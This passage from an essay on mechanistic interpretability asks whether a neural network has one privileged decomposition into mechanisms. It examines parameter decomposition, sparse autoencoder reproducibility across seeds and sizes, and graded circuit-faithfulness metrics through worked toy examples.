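Someone can easily invent parts that add up to the right weights but have nothing to do with the network. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which each data point gets its own made-up set of weights that gives the network's output on that point and is labelled important only there. One more part, equal to the network's weights minus all the others, is labelled unimportant everywhere. The parts add up to the network's weights, each data point needs only one part, and every output is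 correct. But the result is a lookup table that can be built without looking inside the network. Braun and colleagues had given a similar example with made-up expert networks, one for each task.

As a small example, suppose the inputs to the identity matrix are always pure colours, and let the parts be the projections onto the red, green and blue directions from the first section. These add up to one and a half times the identity, so the remainder is minus half the identity. For the pure red input (1, 0), the red part alone gives the correct output, (1, 0), and the same holds for green and blue. This description takes 15 bits per input, fewer than the undivided matrix takes.

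The trick fails when the supposedly idle parts are restored one at a time. For pure red, the output is (1.25, −0.43) with the red and green parts present, and (0.5, 0) with the red part and the remainder. It returns to (1, 0) only when every part is present. Shrinking each projection to two-thirds of its size doesn't help either. It removes the need for a remainder, but the red part then gives only (0.67, 0), so every input needs all three parts, for a total of 45 bits.

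The parts must add up to the network's weights because otherwise a researcher could decompose a different network that gives the same outputs, such as the one-ReLU alternative to the three-neuron network. They must also be removable in any combination, which rules out the lookup table, whose parts do add up to the weights.

If the parts that are unnecessary for an input can be removed in any combination, explanations of single inputs can also be combined. Suppose the parts in S₁ account for the output on x₁ and those in S₂ for the output on x₂. The union of S₁ and S₂ must then give the right output on both inputs, because the parts added to either set are unnecessary for that set's input. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to merge explanations of single inputs into explanations of whole behaviours, and finally of the network. A monist needs something like this, because separate explanations that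 couldn't be combined would hardly describe one mechanism.

### Recovering known mechanisms

Researchers have tested the methods mainly on toy networks for which they think they know the correct decomposition. The simplest network represents five features with two neurons. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and an input containing only the third feature multiplies the other four columns by zero. Braun and colleagues therefore expected one part per column. Singular value decomposition, a standard tool that splits a matrix into perpendicular rank-one pieces, can't find five parts because this matrix has rank two.

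The attribution-based method recovered the columns' directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means the same direction), but made their lengths about 11% too short. The stochastic method of Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the directions to three decimal places and the lengths to within 1%. It recovered directions equally well in a network with forty features and ten neurons. In both networks the features were sparse, so most inputs lay on or near the axes of the input space. These results show on a larger scale what the first row of the table shows, where the data pick out the axis pieces.

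A harder toy network computes 100 functions of the form xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. An input matrix carries the inputs to the neurons, and an output matrix carries the results out. Both methods split the input matrix into 100 parts, one per function. The attribution-based method also split the output matrix into about 100 parts, while the stochastic method split it into the fifty always-active pieces mentioned in the first section, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single 50-dimensional part.

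They think the newer answer is correct because its parts mix functions less and match the network's weights more closely, and they blame the older answer on a poor choice of k. They also admit that they were unsure beforehand which answer was right. Because they used the method's output to help decide what the mechanisms in this matrix were, the network was not an independent test of the method in this case.

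The stochastic method itself split the second matrix into roughly one piece per function when the penalty on importance was too high. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this splitting to a technical flaw that let some multipliers fall below zero, and fixing the flaw largely removed the splitting. The monist can fairly count this as a disagreement that turned out to be an error.

The methods can also find mechanisms that span several layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues spread 51 neurons over three layers, the stochastic method found parts for all 102 functions, each using neurons in every layer. The results varied somewhat with the random starting point. The attribution-based method had difficulty with more than two layers.

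### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

The adversarial method is the first of the three that its developers applied to all of a language model's weight matrices except those that convert tokens to activations and back. Bushnaq and colleagues split the other 24 matrices of their 67-million-weight model into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these stayed in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text, or 2.1% of those in use.

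Many of the subcomponents have recognisable functions, and some of these functions span several attention heads. Researchers often label a single head the "previous token head" because it attends mostly to the preceding word. In this model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent produced that behaviour in several heads. Deleting the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent words, while deleting most other subcomponents of that matrix had little effect. This is direct evidence that heads can be the wrong units for decomposing a model.

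The account still leaves out a good deal. With only the important subcomponents in place at each position, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, and they say they picked a favourable case. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

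Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs and leaving everything else in a single large part. They extracted the mechanisms for CSS, the language that styles web pages, from a four-block transformer with about 7% of the computation that its full decomposition had taken. In a twelve-block model, they deleted and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. Because a targeted decomposition leaves most of the network in one part, a monist can accept both it and a full decomposition only if the full one subdivides that large part without cutting across the targeted parts.

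### The princess and her crown

The language model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked, without an adversary, for the smallest set of subcomponents that would keep "her" likely.

They found six subcomponents, in two pathways. Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". By most standards in circuit research this would be an excellent result, since the explanation is short, easy to understand and more accurate than the model.

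An adversary that could restore any subcomponents outside the set of six, wholly or in part, reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. Restoring them at random did not reveal this weakness, because the probability was then 0.969. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress the pathways that would predict other words. When they repeated the search with the adversary present, they found a set of 150 subcomponents that kept the probability of "her" at 0.443 under attack.

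| Subcomponents kept | Others removed | Others restored at random | Others restored by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The smaller account is partly right. Its subcomponents match the strongest pathways in the larger one almost exactly, and deleting one of them from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". But the rest of the model also matters here, contrary to the smaller account. Anyone who had stopped at six subcomponents would have had no reason to doubt that account, which is why the monist should want tests this severe.

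Bushnaq and colleagues say that the 150 subcomponents are not the final answer either. Their search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model's own 0.586, and the larger set alone gives 1.000. They treat better-than-model scores as a further sign that small circuits are unfaithful, and the larger set also scores better than the model. The size of the set also depends on how heavily the search penalises each subcomponent. They used a penalty of 0.09 for the sentence about the princess and 0.05 for a matching sentence about a prince, where the search kept 160 subcomponents.

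More importantly for monism, both sets come from the same list of subcomponents. The adversary showed that one selection from the list was incomplete, but it did not compare the list with another way of dividing the weights. The case therefore supports requiring mechanistic faithfulness but does not support premise 4.

### How the layers are drawn

The losses measure simplicity by rank, which is a property of a single matrix. Braun and colleagues point out that a computation spread over several layers may get a higher rank, and so look more complex, than essentially the same computation performed in one layer. They regard this as a defect because they want parts that reflect the algorithm a network has learned, not its architecture.

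The count can be arbitrary, as in the case of an attention head. The information a head passes on depends only on the product of its value and output matrices. If we count the matrices separately, a part that carries one number through the head has rank one in each, for a total of two. If we multiply them together first, the same part has a total rank of one. Using the bit values given above, describing the part takes 20 bits in the first case and 15 in the second.

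Rank handles changes inside an attention head better. If we insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the value and output weights, every rank-one piece becomes another rank-one piece, and deleting it has the same effect as before. Parameter decomposition therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of basis that makes single query or value coordinates meaningless. It has trouble only with changes that move computation between matrices.

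Braun and colleagues may have seen the effect in a network they wrote by hand. It computes four functions, each with its own ten neurons spread over two layers, so the right division is known. Even in a favourable run chosen from many, some of the output weights for one function were assigned to the part for another. They suspect either that hand-written networks are hard for the method or that the simplicity loss penalises a part too heavily for having weights alone in a layer.

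The stochastic method also favours mechanisms within a single layer, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, because a mechanism that spans three matrices needs at least three subcomponents and the method penalises each one. The division into layers is itself a fact about the network, as a monist might point out, but the network doesn't determine how large the penalty for spanning layers should be. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that ignores layers, and tentatively suggest that one based on degeneracy might work.

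### What counts as simple

Unless the parts are required to be simple, the whole network could count as a single part. The first of the three methods penalizes the rank of each part, the second limits each part to rank one, and the third keeps that limit and also penalizes frequent use.

Bushnaq and colleagues added the last penalty because rank one turned out not to be simple enough. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when their reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a piece in two doesn't reduce the penalty on importance, because one half or the other is still needed each time. So they charge a piece that is important at n positions roughly

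n · log₂(1 + n)

A piece that is important at 200 positions has a penalty of about 1,530. Two pieces that are important at 100 positions each have a combined penalty of about 1,332, so splitting now lowers the total penalty.

The researchers offer an argument for this formula from numerical precision, but say that they chose it largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice. They had also judged that the two computations were unrelated before they had a loss that would separate them. This order matters for monism because the criterion was supposed to determine what the network's units are, but the researchers used an opinion they already held about the units to decide how to change it.

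A monist can reply that scientists often improve an instrument after noticing that its readings look wrong. An astronomer who sees every star doubled, for example, assumes the telescope is at fault and repairs it. This is reasonable when there is an independent way to recognise a wrong reading, as there is for hand-written networks and the simplest toy models. For a language model, however, the main check is whether people can understand the pieces, and they might not be able to understand the network's real mechanisms.

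### Parts that share a neuron

Premise 2 requires mechanisms to add up in weight space, but the functions that weights compute don't generally add up in the same way. Suppose part P makes a ReLU neuron read x₁ and write to the first output, and part Q makes the same neuron read x₂ and write to the second, with all weights equal to 1. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, P alone gives outputs of 1 and 0. With P + Q, the neuron reads x₁ + x₂ and writes to both outputs, so the same inputs give 1 and 1. Q changes the second output even though the input it reads is 0.

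By the methods' standards, Q is therefore important for an input unrelated to it, and P and Q are not separate mechanisms of this network. If each part were spread over many neurons and shared only a few of them with any other part, the interference could be small enough for a later ReLU to remove. This is how theories of superposition explain networks that compute more functions than they have neurons.

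Braun and colleagues call this requirement the assumption of parameter linearity and say that only experiments can show whether real networks satisfy it. They tested it on the network with 100 functions by removing half of the parts at random. The output usually changed little unless the removed half included parts needed for the input, in which case the error rose sharply. A minority of parts also carried some of a second function, and removing those damaged the output when that function was in use. Braun and colleagues also cite theories of superposition in which mechanisms combine by addition, and they take these as tentative support for the assumption in larger networks.

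Other researchers search weight space for directions that don't have to add up to the network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* describes one such method, local loss landscape decomposition, by Chrisman and colleagues. It learns directions from which it can rebuild the gradients for individual inputs. Someone can therefore accept that training writes mechanisms into the weights and still reject premise 2.

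Interference also affects how much the researcher's settings matter. Bushnaq and colleagues note that if unused mechanisms had exactly no effect on the output, then under otherwise ideal conditions even the smallest penalty on importance would make the decomposition they want the best one. The balance between accuracy and using few parts would then hardly matter, as premise 4 requires. But when mechanisms interfere because they share neurons, every part has some effect on almost every input. Training then has to weigh small errors against the number of parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues write that the weights on the losses express how much "we care about each property".

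## Whether repeated decompositions of one network agree

The argument from the weights depends on its fourth premise, that only one set of vectors meets the conditions. Researchers can test this by decomposing the same network twice from different random starting points (seeds). If only one set meets the conditions and the method reliably finds it, the two runs should give the same parts, and a run with room for extra parts should leave that room unused.

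### Measuring agreement

Two runs may list the same parts in a different order, so a comparison has to pair them up first. Mean maximum cosine similarity pairs each vector in run A with the closest vector in run B and averages the results:

MMCS(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ_a max_b cos(a, b)

Here |A| is the number of vectors in A. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

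Suppose run A splits the 2×2 identity matrix along the axes, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and run B splits it along the diagonals, with vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The closest match for each vector in A has a cosine of 0.71, so the score is 0.71. The score is fairly high even though the runs share no vector, because every line in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of the diagonals. Random vectors in hundreds of dimensions score much lower, so a score means little unless we know what random vectors would score in the same number of dimensions.

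The measure can also match several vectors to the same partner. If A has (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) while B has (1, 0) and (0, 1), it matches both of A's vectors to (1, 0) and gives a score of 0.98, although nothing in A resembles (0, 1). Matching B's vectors to A's instead gives 0.64. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) prefer a strict one-to-one pairing for this reason, though the two approaches gave nearly the same results on their data.

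The cosine between two rank-one matrices is the cosine between their read vectors times the cosine between their write vectors. An axis piece and a rotated piece of the identity therefore have a cosine of 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, which is lower than the 0.71 for either pair of vectors.

### Two decompositions of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this measure to their adversarial decomposition of a small language model, and to transcoders trained on the same model:

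| What they compared | Similarity across seeds | Similarity before training |
|---|---|---|
| Write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Whole components | 0.32 | |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 | |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 | |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 | |
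| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.61 | |

The two runs agree much more than chance would predict, but they are far from finding the same parts. The 0.28 figure for rank-one subcomponents is not separate evidence against the monist, since 0.48 × 0.52 is already about 0.25.

A monist could blame the low scores on parts like the identity matrix, which each run may split differently even when it finds the same whole. In that case, whole components should match well even when their pieces don't, but they score only 0.32. Either few of the disagreements are of this kind, or the researchers grouped the pieces badly, which is possible because they did not tune the grouping carefully.

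In the transcoder results, agreement depends heavily on the training target. Ordinary transcoders score 0.44 when trained to preserve the model's final output and 0.81 when trained to copy each layer's output, likely because fewer solutions can copy every layer. Bushnaq and colleagues don't normally train their subcomponents to copy hidden activations, because a perfect copy would include interference from superposition that doesn't affect the output.

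Better agreement between runs doesn't make the layer-by-layer transcoders more faithful. Olah's transcoder memorised a point that was repeated in its training data, and another run on the same data would probably memorise it too.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these scores. The idea of one correct decomposition appeals to them, but they doubt that it fits how degenerate neural networks are. They think it quite possible that there is "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all of them mechanistically faithful, and that the same is true of sparse autoencoders and similar methods. They would like runs to agree, other things being equal, but they care more about mechanistic faithfulness. If such a space exists, monism is false, and even the method that seemed best suited to prove it could not single out one correct decomposition.

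### Adding capacity

The same researchers also ran their method with between half and four times as many subcomponents as in their main decomposition, an eightfold range. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive in every run, and accuracy and sparsity hardly changed. The main decomposition kept about 10,000 in use, so the two counts presumably include different things. When the researchers increased the number of parts in transcoders from 4,000 to 32,000, the number alive grew almost in proportion.

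The monist's best result from parameter decomposition is that the number of parts seems to depend on the network and the loss, not on how many parts the researcher allows. Feature splitting lowers a transcoder's loss, but training a parameter decomposition against an adversary penalises splitting, as it penalises a lookup table.

But the number of parts can stay the same while the parts differ, as with the two splits of the identity matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for splitting directly by measuring the share of parts in a small decomposition that had more than one match, with a cosine above 0.5, in a large one. The share was 57% for transcoders and 2.7% for subcomponents. The 2.7% is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because they also report that subcomponents from different runs were not very similar, and this measure counts a part with no match as not split.

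### Two prompts, decomposed twice

Vigouroux and Sharkey, who decompose only what a model uses on chosen inputs, report much better agreement. In their paper, presented at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, they describe the circuits they recover as reproducible.

They tested this on the same language model with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". They ran the decomposition from two seeds, paired each subcomponent with the one whose matrix was most similar, and compared the read and write vectors within each pair. To measure chance agreement, they replaced the second decomposition with an untrained one. The read vectors agreed closely. The write vectors also agreed well, except in the attention heads' query and key matrices, where they were somewhat less consistent.

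Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the exception to drift, in which the query and key pieces can both rotate away from the original model's directions and still fit each other, so the attention scores stay the same. Training against an adversary apparently doesn't fully prevent this, though it should, since a changed key must still work with the original query.

They also decomposed each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents for both prompts together, 18 had a strong match only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas one, 32 in both, and eight in neither. A monist should welcome this check, because if one decomposition is privileged, the parts for two inputs should be the parts for one input combined with the parts for the other.

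However, the same two prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition of that model. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that their method can merge two subcomponents of the same matrix if they always respond in fixed proportion on the chosen inputs. The merged piece has rank one, while the sum of the two usually has rank two, so the merged piece equals the sum only on those inputs. The 77 parts are therefore not simply a coarser grouping of the 1,708. Two runs can agree closely because they use the same narrow set of inputs, and still disagree with a decomposition based on wider data.

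Runs can also disagree even when everything each one includes is correct. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number, and randomly switched off one of its two attention layers during training so that each layer learned the task. Their decomposition missed many of the duplicate mechanisms, because either copy was enough to give the right output. Two runs could keep different copies, while a complete decomposition would include both.

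### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

Researchers have repeated the training of sparse autoencoders far more often than they have repeated parameter decompositions. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other run, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on a model with 160 million weights, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

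Many of these unshared features had clear explanations, so a feature's interpretability is weak evidence that another run would find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss function's many local optima (solutions that no small change improves). They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide activations rather than a list of what the model actually uses.

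Some of the disagreement comes from training that is too short or uses too little data. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). In one model, 2% of features matched closely after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the autoencoders trained on these smaller samples reconstructed the activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the features would stay the same with more data.

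Agreement also depends on the settings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should prioritise consistency. They reached an average similarity of 0.80 under one-to-one pairing with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active on each input. They chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one. The most frequently active features averaged 0.96 across runs, and the rarest averaged 0.51. TopK autoencoders were among the most consistent types in their experiments, but Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent than the older type that penalises the size of activations.

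Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, though most reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable features.

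The unstable features did not reappear individually, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run. The researchers suggest that different seeds produce different axes for the same region, as with the axis and diagonal pieces of the identity. This would help a monist who is willing to count the region as the real part. But by the researchers' measure of effective dimension, the region takes up about 60% of the space, which is too much to count as one simple mechanism.

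Song and colleagues also show that runs can disagree even when there is a right answer. They generated data from 80 known features and gave the autoencoder room for 160. The learned features matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The first score uses only the 80 directions from each run that best match the true features, while the second pairs all 160, including the spare ones. Low agreement between runs is therefore compatible with the network having one privileged decomposition.

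### Autoencoders of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller units. They base their objection on what happens when the autoencoder's size changes, not on differences between seeds, since 94% of features matched between autoencoders of the same size.

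In "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis", Leask et al. moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed something, while others duplicated information it already had. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the directions a large one had learned, and found that many of those directions broke down further. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others.

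Sparsity can cause this, just as it favoured a separate feature for French questions in the earlier example. Representing a blue square with one "blue square" feature activates fewer features than using separate ones for "blue" and "square", and a large autoencoder can include many such combined features. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of autoencoder size is subjective, though they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

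*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the strongest reply so far. It assumes that activations are exact sums of a few features from a fixed list, and that the inputs cover every combination of features richly enough. It proves that any smaller list that also describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features as the true list on some inputs. No exact list of any size can always use fewer features than the true one. Under further conditions, larger autoencoders should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common.

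The tests used two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components shared at most 15% of their directions, and usually none.

They also found cases where a broad feature, such as one for words beginning with "a", disappeared as the autoencoder grew and then returned at larger sizes. The feature no longer disappeared when they allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active features as the largest. This suggests that splitting may come from allowing too few active features. That could also explain some of what Leask and colleagues saw, because their autoencoders used about 40 active features at nearly every size.

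These results make it harder to dismiss features as accidents of one training run. But the 70% that persist would make up only about 2% of the largest autoencoder. The theorem assumes that true features exist, and it doesn't rule out a longer list of features that uses the same number on each input.

### Separating the explanations

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a run on part of the data and a run on all of it will approach the same features if both runs have the same objective, the data is sufficient, training approaches the best solution, and all the best solutions have the same features. When runs disagree, at least one of these conditions has failed, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

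A network with known mechanisms can. Suppose researchers build one by hand, calculate the loss of the correct decomposition, and compare it with the losses that random starts reach:

| Loss of the correct decomposition | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Lower than the runs reach | Training failed to find the best solution |
| Equal to that of runs with different parts | The loss has several optima |
| Higher than the runs reach | The loss prefers something other than the mechanism |

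Nobody knows the correct decomposition of a language model, but when two runs disagree, researchers can continue both until their losses stop falling. If one run's loss ends clearly higher, that run found a poor solution. Researchers should compare the losses and not rely on general quality scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that only seven of 34 such scores could reliably tell similar autoencoders apart.

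If the losses are equal, the next step is to group pieces that always work together, in case the runs have only divided the same parts differently. Any remaining disagreement calls for a test that neither run was trained to pass, such as an edit Vigouroux and Sharkey made to a larger model. They swapped the write directions of its subcomponents for "np" and "pd", and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". If such an edit works with one decomposition and fails with the other, the original criterion was too loose. If two decompositions cut across each other and both keep passing such tests, that is evidence against monism.

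Agreement between seeds also needs testing, because it could depend on the data. When the network is an identity matrix, inputs on the axes favour pieces along the axes, and inputs on the diagonals favour rotated pieces. Runs with different seeds could therefore all produce the same decomposition on each dataset, even though the decomposition changes from one dataset to the other. To check for this, researchers should change the data while keeping the network fixed, as Peng and colleagues did.

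Researchers should also change the network while keeping the data fixed, for example by using a network with random weights as a control. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found that autoencoders trained on random transformers can still produce features with plausible explanations. Features that appear as readily in a random network as in the trained one can't be evidence of what the trained network learned.

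A stricter control uses two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways, such as the three-neuron network with a bypass and its one-ReLU equivalent. A sound method should decompose them into different parts. A transcoder trained only to imitate their outputs would have identical training data for both, so it could return the same parts from every seed and still be wrong about at least one network.

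## Whether faithfulness comes in degrees

So far, every decomposition that describes a language model using few active parts has introduced errors. If only an error-free decomposition counts as faithful, none of these is faithful, and monism, the claim that at most one decomposition is faithful, is true of language models merely because it allows for none. The more interesting view is that faithfulness comes in degrees. The monist must then claim instead that at most one decomposition is most faithful.

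The new claim can easily become empty. Under any ranking, whether or not it concerns neural networks, at most one item can be better than all the rest, because two items can't each be better than the other. To say something about networks, the monist has to claim that one decomposition actually is better than all the rest, and this requires a ranking that can compare any two decompositions.

### From yes-or-no to a scale

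Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made an early case for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. At the time, researchers often explained a language system's decision with a heat-map showing which input words had mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers kept treating faithfulness as all or nothing, then refuting methods with counterexamples, and they expected this to continue indefinitely. They argued that an interpretation only approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and asked others to develop measures of whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, perhaps only for certain tasks or certain regions of the input space.

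Their argument is sound for methods but not for every individual explanation. There are fewer short explanations than networks, so some networks must share an explanation, which will be wrong about at least one of them. But it can still be exactly right about another. For example, the division of the three-neuron network into A and B loses nothing. A monist can therefore keep the yes-or-no notion of faithfulness for toy networks and accept degrees only where no short explanation is exact.

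Causal abstraction has a graded form too. The exact version requires the network and the algorithm to agree after every intervention. The approximate version measures the distance between them after each intervention and combines the distances into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy does this by counting failures, which is how the AND network could score 81.25%.

But there is more than one way to combine the distances. Suppose algorithm P is off by 0.1 after each of 100 interventions, while algorithm Q is exactly right after 99 of them and off by 5 after the last. Q has the smaller average error (0.05 against 0.1), but P has the smaller worst error (0.1 against 5). To say which algorithm is closer to the network, a monist must first decide whether rare large errors matter more than frequent small ones.

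### Scores that depend on the test

Research on circuits has used graded scores for years. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a typical definition:

Faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is performance averaged over the data, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. A separate completeness score measures whether ablating the circuit itself does as much damage as ablating the whole model.

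The score depends on what value replaces an ablated neuron's output. Take neuron A of the three-neuron network as the circuit, m as the output, and 3 and 1 as the inputs. The full network gives 2. If we replace ablated neurons' outputs with zero, A alone gives 2 and the empty circuit gives 0, so A scores 1. If we instead use each neuron's mean over the two earlier inputs, (3, 1) and (1, 4), the replacement values are 1 for A and 1.5 for B. The circuit then gives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and the empty circuit gives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so A scores (3.5 − 2.5)/(2 − 2.5) = −2.

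Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined this problem in language models. They list six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to alter nodes, edges or whole paths
- which values to write in
- at which token positions
- whether to destroy the signal or restore it
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

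No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all six choices the same way. They found that small, reasonable-looking changes often led to very different scores.

Miller and colleagues attribute the difference between the two scores to a change in what the circuit has to do, not to noise. Mean ablation removes information that varies across the dataset and leaves in what is constant, such as general grammar. Under zero ablation, the circuit would have to supply the grammar as well. A monist can accept this and say that the two scores are answers to different questions. But then a circuit can be most faithful only for a given question, which somebody has to choose.

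Zero is the easiest replacement value to criticise, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a model. Agreeing to avoid zero wouldn't be enough, though, because scores can also differ between the alternatives. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits by writing in activations from an altered prompt. When its circuits for a task about Python documentation were tested with mean ablation instead, those in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to make every sum one too high. Ablating certain attention heads removed all the off-by-one answers and restored all the ordinary ones, whether the researchers used zeros, means or values specific to each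 prompt.

Some tests are stricter than others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits that hold up under mean ablation but aren't fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a method that replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. But the tests can't all be ordered by strictness, because some measure different qualities, so a monist can't rank decompositions by the strictest test each one passes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* scores circuits separately for faithfulness, sufficiency, necessity and size. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit research, recommends using several measures rather than any single one. On some tasks in its tests, a higher faithfulness score went with better performance after the model was pruned, and on others it went with worse performance.

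### Three decompositions and an exchange rate

A panel of measures can leave two decompositions unranked, each better in some respect. Two measures are enough for this. Suppose that three decompositions of the same network have these errors and lengths:

| Decomposition | Length | Error per input |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2,000 bits | 0.40 |
| Middle | 8,000 bits | 0.10 |
| Fine | 40,000 bits | 0.02 |

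None of the three is better than another on both error and length, because each reduction in error adds length. They form what economists call a Pareto frontier. Miller and colleagues cite a suggestion by Lee Sharkey that ideal circuits lie on a frontier of faithfulness, completeness and simplicity. Simplicity is needed because the entire network trivially achieves perfect faithfulness and completeness.

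To pick one, we need to decide how many extra bits of length we would accept to remove 0.01 of error. Going from coarse to middle adds 6,000 bits and removes 0.30 of error, or 200 bits for each 0.01. Going from middle to fine adds 32,000 bits and removes 0.08, or 4,000 bits for each 0.01. The coarse decomposition is therefore best if we would accept fewer than 200 bits, the middle one if we would accept between 200 and 4,000, and the fine one if we would accept more than 4,000.

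Measuring both length and error in bits makes the exchange rate between them depend on the number of inputs, so it doesn't give the monist the fixed rate they hoped for. If the errors in the table are bits per input, a decomposition's total is its length plus the bits needed to correct its errors on n inputs. The coarse decomposition has the smallest total for fewer than 20,000 inputs, the middle one for 20,000 to 400,000, and the fine one for more than 400,000.

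People who agree on an exchange rate between bits and error still have to choose how to use it. Suppose a fourth decomposition has 30,000 bits and an error of 0.06. None of the other three has both fewer bits and a lower error, yet the fourth isn't the best at any exchange rate, because whenever it beats the middle one, the fine one beats it. Someone with a strict limit of 35,000 bits would still choose it, because it is the most accurate decomposition that fits.

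A monist might point out that the middle decomposition is best over a wide range of rates, from 200 bits to 4,000. If one description of a real network stayed best while the rate changed twentyfold, that would be good evidence that it reflected something in the network, and a better argument than picking a rate by hand. However, the width of the range depends on which alternatives we have thought of. A new candidate with 15,000 bits and an error of 0.05 would cut the upper end from 4,000 to 1,400.

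### How much robustness to demand

This problem came up during the development of adversarial parameter decomposition, in deciding how robust a decomposition should be. If the adversary has too little freedom to remove and restore the supposedly unimportant parts, spurious decompositions such as the lookup table pass the test.

But the test can also be too strong. Bushnaq and colleagues describe networks in superposition, where many circuits share the same neurons and each idle circuit adds a little noise to the output. Suppose 400 idle circuits affect an output on some input, half by +0.01 and half by −0.01, so their effects cancel. An adversary that removes only the negative ones shifts the output by 2, which might well change the answer, although no idle circuit matters by itself. A fully robust decomposition would have to list all 400 as important for this input. Bushnaq and colleagues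 think this requirement would exclude decompositions we should regard as valid.

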